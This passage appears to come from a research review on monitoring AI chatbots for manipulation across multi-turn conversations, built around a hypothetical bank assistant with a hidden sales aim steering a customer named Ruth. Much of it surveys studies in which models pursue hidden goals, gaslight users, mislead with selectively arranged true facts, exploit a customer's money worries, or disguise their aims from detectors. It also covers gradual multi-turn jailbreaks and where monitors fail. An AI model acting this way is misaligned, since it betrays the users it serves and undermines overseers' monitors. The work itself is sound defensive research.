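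The comparison is still loose. The chatbot and human conversations came from different collections, so the people seeking help may have had different problems. Someone who wants practical help will get advice in every turn, whether from a person or a chatbot. The three models are also several years old.

Even so, the finding complicates using repetition to detect manipulation. In the worked example with two acts, the manipulative assistant was the one that kept repeating itself, but here chatbots with no known hidden purpose repeat their moves at nearly twice the human rate. A monitor with a baseline drawn from human supporters would flag ordinary chatbots, so the baseline needs to come from harmless chatbot conversations.

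A detector that relies on the order of moves may have to relearn the usual transition probabilities, meaning how likely each move is to follow another, for each new model. Zhan and colleagues rewarded small models during training for varying their supportive moves, which cut repetition by 26% in a model with 4 billion parameters. An update intended to make a chatbot less repetitive could change its transition probabilities without making it any more or less manipulative.

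Repetition doesn't seem to help a chatbot keep its users, either. In Zhan and colleagues' data, people were somewhat less willing to talk again with chatbots that repeated themselves more (a correlation of −0.29). A manipulative assistant might therefore do better by varying its moves, in which case a monitor that treated repetition as the warning sign would be looking for the opposite of the real pattern.

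The study also suggests that a monitor should track what each turn does. BERTScore, a standard measure of similarity in meaning, was almost the same for consecutive turns by chatbots (0.86) and by people (0.87). The difference between chatbots and people showed up clearly only once each turn was labeled by what it did.

Long conversations can also drift without anyone steering them. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had copies of the same model debate each other for 20 turns on controversial topics. They converted each message into a list of numbers representing its meaning and subtracted the average for its topic. Different models' messages were similar at first, but by the end each model had moved to its own region, with a characteristic style and way of arguing. This also happened when the two copies had no sides to defend. A steady change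 in tone over a long conversation is therefore weak evidence of a plan.

When two different models debated, each tended to move towards the other's region, but Claude Haiku changed little and strongly affected its partners, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. This is a problem for studies with simulated users. GPT-4o played every user in CogManip, so some of the movement from framing to pressure may come from how the other models respond to GPT-4o. In AnthroBench, Gemini 1.5 Pro was both the main simulated user and one of the models under test. Ibrahim and colleagues tried other simulated users for some of their models, and the broad categories of behaviour kept the same ranking. This suggests that the choice of simulated user doesn't greatly change which behaviours are most common, but it could still affect the order in which they appear.

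## Should a conversation count as manipulative because of its tactics or its effect?

A detector learns from examples that someone has labelled. There are three main ways to decide which conversations to label as manipulative: look for manipulative tactics in the model's replies, ask whether the model was pursuing a hidden aim, or measure whether the conversation changed what the person believed or did. Most studies of order use labels for tactics or other behaviour, which leave open whether the behaviour affected anyone. (CogManip also scores the user's resistance, but its user is a language model.)

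### Where the labels disagree

Three variations on Ruth's conversation show how the labels differ. In the first, she reads the recommendation in turn 8, remembers that she may need the money for her mother's care, and leaves her savings where they are. In the second, an assistant with no commission to earn accurately describes five funds and accounts, and Ruth picks the Harbour Income Fund because she likes the name. In the third, an honest assistant shows her that another easy-access account pays more interest, and she moves all £40,000.

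| What happens | Manipulative tactics? | Hidden aim? | Change in Ruth? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tactics fail | Yes | Yes | No |
| A neutral list leads to a bad choice | No | No | Yes |
| An honest argument succeeds | No | No | Yes |

For a monitor, labeling by effect gives the wrong answer in every case. The failed attempt is the most debatable case because Ruth loses nothing, but the same assistant will talk to the bank's next customer, who may not think of the withdrawal penalty. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that persuasion tests that measure belief change overlook whether a model will try to persuade people on harmful topics, such as joining a terrorist group.

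Counting only harmful changes would deal with the honest argument but not with the neutral list. It would also require the labeller to know what is good for Ruth.

Effects matter more than tactics in law and in decisions about releasing a model. Akbulut and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques only when they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Google DeepMind (2026) has an exploratory threshold for models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically. Both standards are reasonable for a regulator or company deciding which manipulation is serious enough to act on, but a monitor has to detect the manipulation before anyone can make that decision.

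### Four experiments with people

Four sets of experiments measured how conversations with a chatbot affected real people. Akbulut and colleagues ran one set, and Shen and colleagues ran another. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, asked people to choose between products or between ways of handling a personal problem. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had people discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about.

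| Study | Participants | Length of conversation | Outcome | What the analysis compared with the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akbulut and colleagues | 10,101 in the UK, US and India | At least 5 exchanges | Belief or preference; willingness to act or give up money | Assigned condition; whether each cue occurred |
| Shen and colleagues | 1,035 in the UK and US | 5–10 exchanges | Belief, from 0 to 100 | Scores and predictions from whole conversations |
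| Sabour and colleagues | 233, recruited through WeChat and Prolific | At least 10 turns | Ratings of four options | Assigned condition |
| Costello and colleagues | 3,996 in the US | 4–5 user messages on average | Belief, from 0 to 100; in one experiment, mock social media posts | Assigned condition; accuracy of the model's claims |

None of the four studies tested whether the order of the assistant's moves affected the outcome, or whether conversations with more moves had larger effects. Sabour and colleagues came closest to testing order when they checked whether people became easier to influence over the three scenarios, but that is the order of whole conversations. Shen and colleagues used language models to predict belief change from complete transcripts. The models could have used the order of the turns, but the researchers did not shuffle the turns to find out.

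### More tactics, similar effects

Akbulut and colleagues randomly assigned participants to three conditions. Some talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal and was told to use particular manipulative cues. Others talked to the same model, which again had a hidden goal but was told not to deceive or invent facts. The rest turned over cards with one-sided arguments, so the study compares the conversations with biased reading material.

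In the conversations about public policy, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative cue when it had instructions to use such cues, and 8.8% when it had only the hidden goal. The two conditions differed much less in their effects, which are given below as odds ratios relative to people who read the cards.

| Outcome, public policy | Instructed to use cues | Hidden goal only |
|---|---|---|
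| Moved at least halfway to full agreement | 1.46 | 1.39 |
| Switched sides | 2.10 | 1.83 |
| Agreed to sign a petition | 1.34 | 1.25 |
| Gave up part of a bonus as a donation | 1.25 | 1.25 |

Frequent cues were not associated with clearly larger effects. Among people who started on the opposite side, about 49% switched when the model was told to use cues, 46% when it was given only the goal, and 31% after reading the cards. None of the differences between the two versions of the model was statistically significant.

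The instructions did make a difference elsewhere. In finance, the odds ratio for strengthening a preference was 4.76 with them and 3.53 without. In health, the odds ratio for switching preference was 1.42 with them and 0.79 without. But the researchers checked their automatic judge only on public policy and did not count cues in the other two areas. Extra cues may have caused these differences, or the instructions may have made the model more forceful in some other way.

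Akbulut and colleagues also checked whether particular cues in a conversation were associated with a change in the person. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change. Disparaging an out-group and raising doubts about the people and institutions around the user were both associated with more change. Turn 6 of Ruth's conversation comes close to raising such doubts. However, the researchers did not correct for the number of comparisons they made, so these results are best treated as hypotheses to test.

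They also don't show that appeals to fear backfire. A model may appeal to fear when someone resists, and people who resist are less likely to change their minds anyway. A count of appeals can't separate these two explanations, but knowing when they occurred would help. If most came after an objection, resistance could explain the result.

Sabour and colleagues compared tactics with hidden aims more directly. In each scenario, people rated one good option and three harmful ones, talked to GPT-4o, and then rated the options again. One scenario involved a fitness tracker with a low initial price and a costly subscription. GPT-4o played one of three assistants. The neutral assistant tried to help. The manipulative assistant was told it would earn points for steering people towards a particular harmful option. The third had the same incentive plus a list of established manipulation tactics.

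The latest abstract puts the effect of the two manipulative assistants at odds ratios between 5.24 and 7.96, compared with the neutral one. It reports no clear evidence that the list of tactics helped overall. An earlier version gives the share of cases in which people switched to a harmful option:

| Assistant | Financial choices | Emotional choices |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 12.8% |
| Hidden aim | 61.4% | 42.3% |
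| Hidden aim and list of tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

(The abstract of that version gives 35.8% and 62.3% for the first two financial figures.)

A hidden aim alone therefore seems enough to do harm. But the assistant without the list still had to choose a strategy before each reply and knew something about the person's personality, so it was probably using tactics of its own. The experiment was also small, with roughly 116 decisions per cell, and could easily have missed a real advantage of ten percentage points for the list of tactics.

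The neutral assistant may have had an unintended effect. After talking to it, people switched to a harmful option in more than a quarter of financial decisions, though some switched from another harmful option. Sabour and colleagues suspect that biases in the model caused this. People may also have changed their minds on their own, which the study couldn't check because no group rated the options twice without a conversation. A label based on effect would count all these conversations as manipulative.

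Tactics may make manipulation easier to notice without making it work better. After the financial scenarios, 28.9% of people who talked to the assistant with the list of tactics mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13.2% of those who talked to the assistant with only a hidden aim. Each group had about 39 people, so the difference is about six people. If the difference holds up, a detector trained on familiar tactics would be best at catching the manipulation people are already most likely to spot.

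### Honest arguments change minds too

Costello and colleagues recruited people who rated their belief in a conspiracy theory between 25 and 75 out of 100. A language model then argued either for or against the theory, and participants rated their belief again. Fact-checks classified 91% of the theories as false.

In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed raised belief by 13.6 points when it promoted the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against it. In the second, standard GPT-4o produced shifts of 11.9 and 12.9 points. The model was allowed to invent evidence for either side in both experiments. When it had to use only accurate claims in the third experiment, arguing against the theory still lowered belief by 11.0 points, but promoting it raised belief by only 4.6.

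Honest argument produced the 11-point fall, which is about as large as the effect of lying in the other direction. Raising the threshold for an effect label would make this problem worse. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved at least 40 points in the model's direction, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. A detector trained to find shifts of that size would learn mostly from conversations in which someone gave up a false belief.

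The effect also depends on when and how researchers measure it. In the first experiment, people whose belief in a theory had grown stronger then had a second conversation, in which a model corrected the false claims. Their belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. The manipulative conversation would therefore count as a success only if belief were measured before the correction.

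In the fourth experiment, people wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation. Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4 raised belief in the theory by 23.2 and 20.9 points, but the proportion of people willing to share a post supporting it rose by less than nine percentage points, an increase that was not statistically significant. Labeling conversations by what people said they believed would therefore mark many more as harmful than labeling them by what people said they would post.

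Checking for false statements, the most obvious tactic, can miss manipulation that uses true ones. When GPT-4o had to be accurate, fact-checks rated 5.9% of its checkable claims in favour of a conspiracy theory as false, down from 22.8%, but it still raised belief somewhat. Costello and colleagues attribute this to paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements, for example by omitting context or placing two facts side by side to suggest a link. A per-turn fact-checker would pass most of these replies. A monitor that read several turns might notice what was missing, but the experiment did not test whether the arrangement of the facts mattered.

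The fourth experiment also shows why a label for intent shouldn't rely on instructions alone. When GPT-5.2 was instructed to promote a conspiracy theory, it tried to do so in only 21.4% of conversations. In 62.5% it argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14.0 points on average. A dataset labelled by instructions would count these conversations as manipulation.

Costello and colleagues avoided this mistake by using a method from Kowal and colleagues to check whether the model had tried to persuade people in the assigned direction. The automatic judge agreed with human coders 84% of the time (kappa = 0.66). It needed only the model's first substantive reply, because the model openly argued for one side. The true purpose of Ruth's assistant would be much harder to identify from its first reply, which only sympathises with her.

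### Predicting belief change from a transcript

Shen and colleagues tested whether manipulation detectors also identify the conversations that change people's beliefs most. GPT-4o scored all 1,035 conversations using prompts from four earlier bodies of research on manipulation and persuasion. Eight of the nine scores had almost no correlation with the size of the belief change (−0.05 to 0.04). The ninth, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of 0.14.

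The researchers then gave four language models the transcript and the person's initial rating, and asked them to predict the final rating. The predicted and actual changes correlated at between 0.38 and 0.46. Adding the person's demographics and personality scores made no consistent difference.

The models could predict to some extent whose beliefs would move more, but most of them predicted the size of the change no better than a rule that always predicts no change. Beliefs moved by about 16 points on average, in one direction or the other, so that rule would be wrong by about 16 points on average. GPT-4o, the best of the four models, was wrong by 14.3 points on average, and the other three by between 15.6 and 16.6.

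Part of the correlation may also come from the initial rating, because someone who starts at 95 has little room to move up. Comparing the results with a prediction from that rating alone would show how much the conversation adds. The comparison with the detectors is also uneven, because they were tested mainly against the size of the change, while the predictors also had to get its direction right. Even so, the detectors' near-zero scores are good evidence that detecting tactics can't replace measuring effect.

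### What each label requires of a monitor

Labeling tactics requires only the model's turns, so a monitor trained on those labels can act before a reply reaches the user. But it is hard to get people to agree on what counts as a tactic. When Akbulut and colleagues had experts review a small set of borderline replies, the experts' agreement with the automatic judge was 0.15 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, and their agreement with ordinary people was −0.05.

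A monitor trained on tactics could also miss many conversations that have a hidden aim. Cues appeared in 8.8% of replies, so only about 37% of five-reply conversations would contain at least one if the cues were independent, and fewer would if they clustered.

Labeling a conversation by its effect requires the user's turns or a later measurement, and users may write little. In the experiments by Costello and colleagues, people wrote about 120 words per conversation, while the models wrote between 820 and 2,580. The user's words can also be ambiguous. Ruth's "this is probably true" in turn 7 could reflect a change of mind or just politeness. Asking users whether they had a good experience wouldn't show whether the assistant had influenced them. In the financial scenarios run by Sabour and colleagues, 86.8% of people who talked to the assistant that had only a hidden aim found it helpful.

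The same words can also have different effects on different people. In the health and public policy experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, Indian participants came away with stronger beliefs less often than British and American participants did, but were more willing to act or give up money. A monitor trained on one country's outcomes might therefore fail in another even if the assistant behaved identically.

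Like the labels for individual acts, the label for a whole conversation can determine in advance whether order matters. If annotators call a conversation manipulative whenever at least one reply contains a tactic, a count of tactics reproduces the label perfectly, and a sequence model cannot improve on it. A comparison on such data would favour per-turn classifiers regardless of how manipulation works. Labels based on hidden aims or effects leave open whether order matters, because an aim may show only in how the moves fit together, and an early agreement may affect how a person answers a later request.

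For most monitors, the best target is probably an attempt to pursue a hidden aim, with tactics and effects recorded separately. Ruth's bank could give the assistant a hidden aim in test conversations, as experimenters do, and check that the assistant acted on it. The bank could then check its account records to see whether real customers whose conversations the monitor flagged were more likely to buy the fund and later pay the withdrawal penalty.

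## How well do detectors find manipulation in whole dialogues?

Most research on detecting manipulation uses conversations between people. Annotators read a whole dialogue and label it manipulative or not, and a detector predicts that label from the transcript. The best detectors are right about 80% of the time, but in the most widely used dataset, a program that called every dialogue manipulative would be right 69% of the time.

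### The datasets

*MentalManip* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) contains 4,000 film-script dialogues between two characters, averaging 6.5 utterances each. Three students read each dialogue and decided whether it contained manipulation. If it did, they could choose from 11 techniques, such as feigning innocence and intimidation, and five vulnerabilities in the victim, such as naivety and low self-esteem. Some of these techniques are quite open, so the manipulation label covers more than influence with a hidden purpose.

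Later datasets use sources other than scripted drama. *SELF-PERCEPT* (Khanna, Seth and colleagues, 2025) introduced MultiManip, which uses group conversations from the reality show *Survivor*. *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced ReaMent, which is built from transcripts of web videos. ChatbotManip, by Contro and colleagues, is the only one of the four datasets in which a chatbot does the manipulating.

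| Study | Source of dialogues | Number | Share manipulative | Annotator agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Film scripts | 4,000 | 70% | 0.60 |
| Khanna and colleagues | Reality television | 220 | About half | 0.43 |
| Gao and colleagues | Web videos | 5,000 | 68% | 0.52 |
| Contro and colleagues | Simulated chatbot conversations | 553 | About two thirds | 0.61 |

The agreement figures are versions of kappa for more than two annotators. They are moderate at best, which limits how well any detector can do.

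In ChatbotManip, annotators found manipulation in 84% of conversations where the chatbot was told to use a particular tactic, 75% where it was told only to be persuasive, and 10% where it was told to be helpful. When the chatbot was told only to be persuasive, the most common tactic was gaslighting (56%), which the study defines as making people doubt their own judgement so that they rely more on the manipulator's advice. A company's assistant might well manipulate people even if the company only tells it to be persuasive.

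The way researchers found the film and video dialogues may have made order less important. Manipulation is rare in ordinary talk, so Wang and colleagues searched the scripts for 175 phrases that often occur in manipulative conversations, and kept a dialogue if a sentence matched closely enough. This search supplied just over a quarter of the candidates, and a classifier supplied the rest. Gao and colleagues used key phrases from the same list and a language model. A phrase search is more likely to find manipulation that is recognisable from a single sentence, and would probably miss Ruth's conversation.

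The dialogues are also short. Those in ReaMent average 3.8 turns and 80 words, less than many chatbots write in one reply. This leaves little room for the slow build-up that would justify a sequence monitor.

### Scores against a simple baseline

All three annotators agreed on 2,915 of the film dialogues, and researchers often test detectors on this clearer subset. The table compares five detectors with a baseline that labels every dialogue "manipulative". The last column is calculated from the reported precision and recall.

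| Detector | Accuracy | Manipulative dialogues caught | Harmless dialogues flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "manipulative" | 69% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, given three examples | 72.4% | 79% | 44% |
| Llama-2-13B, trained on the dataset | 76.8% | 84% | 39% |
| GPT-5 Chat | 72.6% | 96% | 80% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.6% | 92% | 64% |
| MiniCPM3-4B, trained on an expanded dataset | 78.6% | 90% | 47% |

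The GPT-4 Turbo and Llama results come from Wang and colleagues, and the other three come from Gao and colleagues. GPT-5 Chat was no more accurate than its predecessor. It caught more manipulation mainly because it flagged nearly every dialogue. Newer models may do better, since GPT-5 Chat and Claude Haiku 4.5 are both more than a year old.

MiniCPM3-4B, the most accurate of the five, is a small model with 4 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues had a larger model write extra dialogues and explain their labels. They trained the small model first on the explanations, then to answer only yes or no. It still flagged almost half of the harmless dialogues. On ReaMent, the same method raised another small model's score to 81.2%, and that model flagged 23% of harmless dialogues. GPT-5 Chat scored 70.9% there, about the same as always answering yes.

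These false-alarm rates are probably higher than a monitor would have in ordinary use, because a search or classifier had already flagged most of the harmless dialogues as suspicious. Wang and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 tended to mistake swearing and general nastiness for manipulation. A detector that relies on hostility would find few cues in the messages from Ruth's assistant, which is polite throughout.

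Identifying the manipulation technique is harder than detecting whether a dialogue is manipulative. On the film dialogues, the best F1 for techniques was 0.49. On ChatbotManip, Gemini 2.5 Pro had an F1 of 0.91 for manipulation in general but only 0.62 averaged over all the labels. This is a problem for count-based monitors and sequence models that work from labels, since they need a record of which tactic occurred where.

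### Asking what each speaker wants

A detector can use the whole dialogue without modelling its order. *Detecting Conversational Mental Manipulation with Intent-Aware Prompting* (Ma, Na and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method, intent-aware prompting, that does this in two steps. A language model first reads the full dialogue and writes a short summary of what each speaker is trying to achieve. It then rereads the dialogue with both summaries and decides whether there is manipulation.

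With GPT-4, this method raised accuracy on a sample of the film dialogues from 67.7% to 72.6%. Missed cases fell from 187 to 130, while false alarms rose from 96 to 110. Asking the model to reason step by step gave 70.3% accuracy.

The summaries probably helped GPT-4 recognise manipulation, although some of the improvement could have come from it flagging more dialogues in general. The summaries led to a net 71 extra flags, of which 57 were correct. If GPT-4 had picked 71 dialogues at random from those it had previously cleared, only about 37 would have been manipulative.

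When Gao and colleagues tried the method on three small models, accuracy on the film dialogues fell for all three, from 62.4% to 46.1% in the worst case.

Ma and colleagues also had people check the summaries for 50 manipulative dialogues, and 82% of the summaries identified the right manipulator. They did not check whether the summaries also attribute bad motives to innocent speakers. For Ruth's conversation, the more likely failure is that the model takes the assistant's words at face value. It could easily summarise the assistant's aim as helping a worried customer protect her savings, which is the impression the assistant is trying to give Ruth.

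SELF-PERCEPT, the method by Khanna and colleagues, first prompts the model to list what each person says and does, including mismatches such as agreeing with a sigh. A second prompt has it infer their attitudes from the list and name any manipulation techniques. On the *Survivor* dialogues, GPT-4o reached 42% accuracy this way, compared with 39% when given examples and 34% with step-by-step reasoning. The three-point lead is about seven of the 220 dialogues.

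The scores are questionable. The paper gives SELF-PERCEPT a precision of 0.31, a recall of 0.20 and an F1 of 0.37, but F1 can't be higher than both precision and recall if all three are averaged in the same way. And if accuracy means getting the exact set of techniques right, a program that always answered "none" would score about 50%, because about half the dialogues contain no manipulation.

### What a single reply gives away

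None of the studies so far tested a detector on less than the whole dialogue, so they don't show whether reading all of it helps. Wang and colleagues have some of the data needed for such a test. Their annotators could highlight the passages they found manipulative, and the researchers used these highlights to review the labels. If most highlights cover a single line, a per-turn classifier might do nearly as well as one that reads the whole dialogue.

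In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) compare models' replies with and without a sales goal, though only for one exchange at a time. They had 15 language models play company chat assistants. In one example, an airline customer who is very short of money asks whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. With no sales goal, the model recommended the refund in all 20 attempts. When told to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher, citing the customer's tight finances. Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the option they were told to promote. The exception, GPT-6.1 Sol, did so in at most 2.1% of replies.

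The detectors had to separate replies that used the customer's situation as leverage from replies that pushed the same option in other ways. Guessing would be right half the time. The best per-turn classifier reached 79.3%, and a turn classifier that also read the customer's message reached 83.0%. The best language model without special training averaged 62%.

The gain is under four points, but many replies repeat the relevant part of the customer's message, so a classifier that reads only the reply still sees some of the context. Jiang and colleagues also replaced the customer's disclosure with its opposite, for example changing "money is extremely tight" to "money is not an issue". They kept the 4,226 replies that were exploitative after one version of the message but not after the other. A classifier that reads only the reply can do no better than chance on these, while the one that read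 both the message and the reply was right 96.1% of the time. How much context helps a monitor therefore depends heavily on how common such cases are.

The same study shows how hard it is to infer a hidden aim. Detectors also had to tell whether a push came from the company's instructions or from the model's own preference. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a higher score to a random true case than to a random false one. When the instructions told the assistant to hide its goal, detectors trained on undisguised examples had an AUROC between 53% and 61%, where 50% is chance. Two people who judged 50 of these replies got 56% and 66% right. Training on several styles of instruction, including hidden goals, raised the detectors' AUROC to 84% on models they had not seen. A bank meant to catch hidden aims should therefore include well-disguised ones in its training data.

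Other attempts to label individual replies have had mixed results. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* aimed to warn users about a chatbot's tactics during the conversation. Two of the researchers labelled 100 replies, with kappas of 0.35 to 0.49 between them. A language model's labels agreed with theirs at kappas of only 0.01 to 0.11, barely better than chance. The researchers then abandoned detection and had the manipulative chatbot record its own tactics. In an experiment with 488 people, warnings based on these records reduced the shift in beliefs towards the chatbot's goal by 78%. Good detection would clearly be useful, but a real monitor will not have the chatbot's records.

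*AI Watchdog* (2026) also gives feedback during a conversation, using a classifier that reads each user message with the chatbot's reply. The classifier's labels matched the experimenters' script for about 80% of replies, with an average of 5.7 mismatches in the 28 replies each participant saw. This figure isn't corrected for chance, and a script probably produces clearer examples than a chatbot that chooses its own tactics, so the large improvement over the result above may be smaller than it looks.

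### Has anyone tested order?

| Study | Kind of monitor | Compared with a single turn? | Shuffle test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Whole-transcript judge | No | No |
| Ma and colleagues | Whole-transcript judge | No | No |
| Khanna and colleagues | Whole-transcript judge | No | No |
| Gao and colleagues | Whole-transcript judge | No | No |
| Contro and colleagues | Whole-transcript judge and sequence model | No | No |
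| Jiang and colleagues | Per-turn and context-aware turn classifiers | Yes | No, as there is only one exchange |

None of these studies tested a count-based monitor either, so the whole-transcript judges' scores don't show whether order helped them.

ChatbotManip offers an indirect clue. One of its tactics, reciprocity pressure, means doing someone a small favour before making a request, so order is part of the definition. The network by Contro and colleagues detected this tactic worst of all, even though it reads sentences in sequence, which should help. Its F1 was 0.28, compared with 0.51 for Gemini, and it found only 21% of cases. The labels may partly explain this, because annotators' agreement on this tactic was just 0.29.

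A fairer test would average the network's sentence representations, which discards their order, and retrain the final layers. The other small models in the study don't provide this comparison because they also process the text in order.

### Forecasting where a conversation is heading

Some detectors forecast how a conversation will end while it is still going on. In *Conversations Gone Awry* (2018), Zhang and colleagues looked for early signs that a conversation would fail. Lee, Sul and colleagues note in *Vishing-Tactics-Bench* (2026) that such work usually predicts a single yes-or-no outcome. They forecast two kinds of harm in telephone scams, and test how much a record of the scammer's tactics improves the forecast over using the words of the call alone.

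The dataset contains 5,645 synthetic calls in Chinese. Each of the scammers' 35,340 utterances is labeled with its tactic, such as building trust, applying psychological pressure, asking for personal information or telling the victim to move money. After each utterance, the forecaster estimates how likely the scammer is to ask for information or for money within the next one, three or five turns.

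Demands for money are rare, so the study uses average precision, which summarises the share of alarms that are correct across all alarm thresholds. Random guessing would score about 0.02 at predicting a demand in the scammer's next turn.

| What the forecaster uses | With reference labels | With labels from a classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Transition probabilities between tactics | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| Words only, small network | 0.58 | – |
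| Words and tactics, small network | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Words only, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini | 0.51 | – |
| Words and tactics, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini | 0.67 | 0.30 |

The first row shows a Markov model like the one Stolcke and colleagues used for telephone calls, but without any words. It does far better than chance, so the latest tactic helps predict what comes next. Using the words alone works better still, and adding the tactics to them barely changes the small network's performance.

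Tactic labels considerably improve GPT-4.1 mini's detection when they are the reference labels, but seriously worsen it when they come from the classifier. A monitor in use would have to rely on labels like the classifier's. The classifier does worst on demands for money, the most important label here, with an F1 of only 0.58.

Even the reference labels may make the tactics look more useful for forecasting than they are. Two language models assigned them after reading the entire call, so the label on an early utterance could reflect a demand for money that came later, and a forecaster given that label may be receiving information about how the call ends. To rule this out, the labellers would have to read each call only up to the utterance they were labelling.

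A longer history of tactics didn't consistently help. A network given all the earlier tactic labels, but not the words, scored 0.11 on demands for money, well below the Markov model. It may have had too few examples, since only 481 utterances in the dataset demand money. On requests for personal information within three turns, which are much more common, the same network scored 0.71 and the Markov model 0.49, but a model given only the words scored 0.95.

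Adding tactics also improved early warnings only slightly. The test set had 40 calls that moved from requests for information to a demand for money. The small network gave a warning at least one turn ahead in 28 of them (70%) using words alone and in 30 (75%) using words and tactics.

The study doesn't separate the effect of the tactics' order from the effect of their presence. Lee and colleagues could test this by giving a forecaster the number of times each tactic has occurred so far, or by shuffling the earlier labels. All the calls are scams, so a false alarm here is an alarm on a scam that never reached the harm in question. The study doesn't show how often the forecasters would raise an alarm on a genuine call from a bank.

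Some scams unfold over hundreds of messages, too many to reread after every turn, so the detector in *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026) keeps a running summary. In chats with a median length of 469 turns, it flagged the scam after a median of six turns. If it can do this without flagging many harmless chats, the opening messages contain most of the necessary evidence, and there is little reason to model a long sequence. For slower scams, much would depend on what the summary keeps. For example, it might record that a stranger offered affection and asked for money but omit which came first.

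## What do monitors for gradual attacks on models show about reading the sequence?

Research on multi-turn jailbreaks, in which the user steers the model rather than the reverse, includes more of the comparisons missing from research on manipulation. As in Ruth's case, no single message has to look harmful. The datasets are also much larger, and some researchers have removed parts of their detectors to see what each part contributes.

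These results transfer imperfectly to manipulation by an assistant, though. Every message in a jailbreak serves a fixed goal, while an assistant with a sales target also has to answer whatever the customer brings up. A successful jailbreak ends in content that a judge can recognise as forbidden, but Ruth's conversation ends in the recommendation of a legal product that might suit another customer well. Language models also write many of the attacks, often from instructions to start harmlessly and escalate, so a detector may learn patterns specific to how those attacks were generated.

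Some defences against gradual attacks on models don't transfer to manipulation by the assistant. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess the user's intent at every turn before it replies, but nobody can rely on an assistant to monitor itself when it is manipulating the user.

### Blocking the reply that completes the harm

Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, look for the earliest turn at which the model's reply would give the user enough information to cause harm. Their monitor, TurnGate, reads each draft reply together with the whole conversation so far, before the user sees the draft. It either passes the draft or replaces it with a refusal, which ends the conversation. *THRD* (2026) describes a defence that evaluates each reply only after the user has received it, and uses the result at the next turn. That might be too late for Ruth, because the offer to open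 the account is already made in turn 8.

To build a dataset, the researchers had an automated attacker pursue 400 harmful goals in chemistry and cybersecurity, with 20 conversations for each. After each reply, a language model judged whether the attacker had enough information, and the conversation stopped at the first yes. The same program pursued 400 harmless questions that use similar technical vocabulary, which is a good control for topic. This gave 8,000 harmful and 8,000 harmless conversations, and no goal or question appears in both the training and the test data.

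A small model, Qwen3-4B, first learned from a "pass" or "block" label on each turn. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for passing earlier replies and blocking the one that completed the harm, and penalised it for blocking too early, too late or in a harmless conversation.

| Monitor | Harmless conversations blocked | Harmful: blocked at the right turn | Harmful: blocked early | Harmful: missed |
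|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 99.8% |
| GPT-5.2, full conversation | 17.4% | 13.9% | 7.3% | 78.7% |
| GPT-5.2, user's messages only | 35.2% | 29.2% | 29.6% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on whole-conversation labels | 39.1% | 28.2% | 62.9% | 8.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on turn labels | 16.0% | 34.3% | 27.8% | 37.9% |
| TurnGate (the same, plus reinforcement learning) | 16.6% | 41.4% | 40.9% | 17.7% |

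TurnGate has the best balance, but it still blocks one in six harmless conversations, although these are hard cases chosen to resemble attacks.

All of these monitors, including Llama Guard, received the full conversation rather than one turn at a time. Llama Guard's failure therefore shows that earlier turns are of little use to a detector that hasn't learned to combine them. The last three monitors use the same model and input, so the differences between them come from training. Reinforcement learning more than halved the misses at almost the same false-alarm rate.

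Shen, Wei and colleagues argue that a monitor must read the model's replies, because the same questions may be harmless if the answers stay vague. This is plausible, but GPT-5.2 scored better overall when it read only the user's messages, even though it blocked twice as many harmless conversations. The two prompts also differed in other ways, so a fairer test would train TurnGate with and without the replies. A monitor for manipulation must read the replies in any case, because the manipulation is in them.

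The monitor performed worse on topics it wasn't trained on. A version trained on chemistry missed 50.3% of harmful cybersecurity conversations, compared with 20.8% for one trained on cybersecurity. The cybersecurity version missed 41.2% of harmful chemistry conversations, compared with 11.8% for the chemistry version, and blocked 26.1% of harmless ones, compared with 2.6%. An attacker that could retry and change course achieved 26% of its goals on the smallest budget and almost 68% on a budget five times as large. All of these conversations were simulated.

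The target that TurnGate learns to find depends on the information accumulated over the conversation. If a user needs several pieces of information to do harm, they can arrive in any order, although the order may change which reply completes the set. Conversation length might also reveal which conversations are harmful, because the harmful ones stop as soon as the attacker has enough information, while the harmless ones run until the question is fully answered. The study reports no control for this difference.

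### Encoding each turn, then the conversation

The detector in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, from the security company Zscaler, works in two stages. A language encoder first converts each turn separately into a list of numbers that summarises it, and keeps another list for each word or part of a word. A second network then uses the summaries, along with each turn's position and speaker, to compare every turn with every other. It also looks up individual words where they help, and returns one probability that the conversation is a jailbreak. The detector reads at most the latest 24 turns and shortens long ones. The two-stage design takes much less computation than comparing every word in the conversation with every other word.

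The researchers trained it on 98,626 conversations and tested it on 14,038 others, of which 42% were jailbreaks. It reached an F1 of 93.94%.

| Detector | Jailbreaks caught | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
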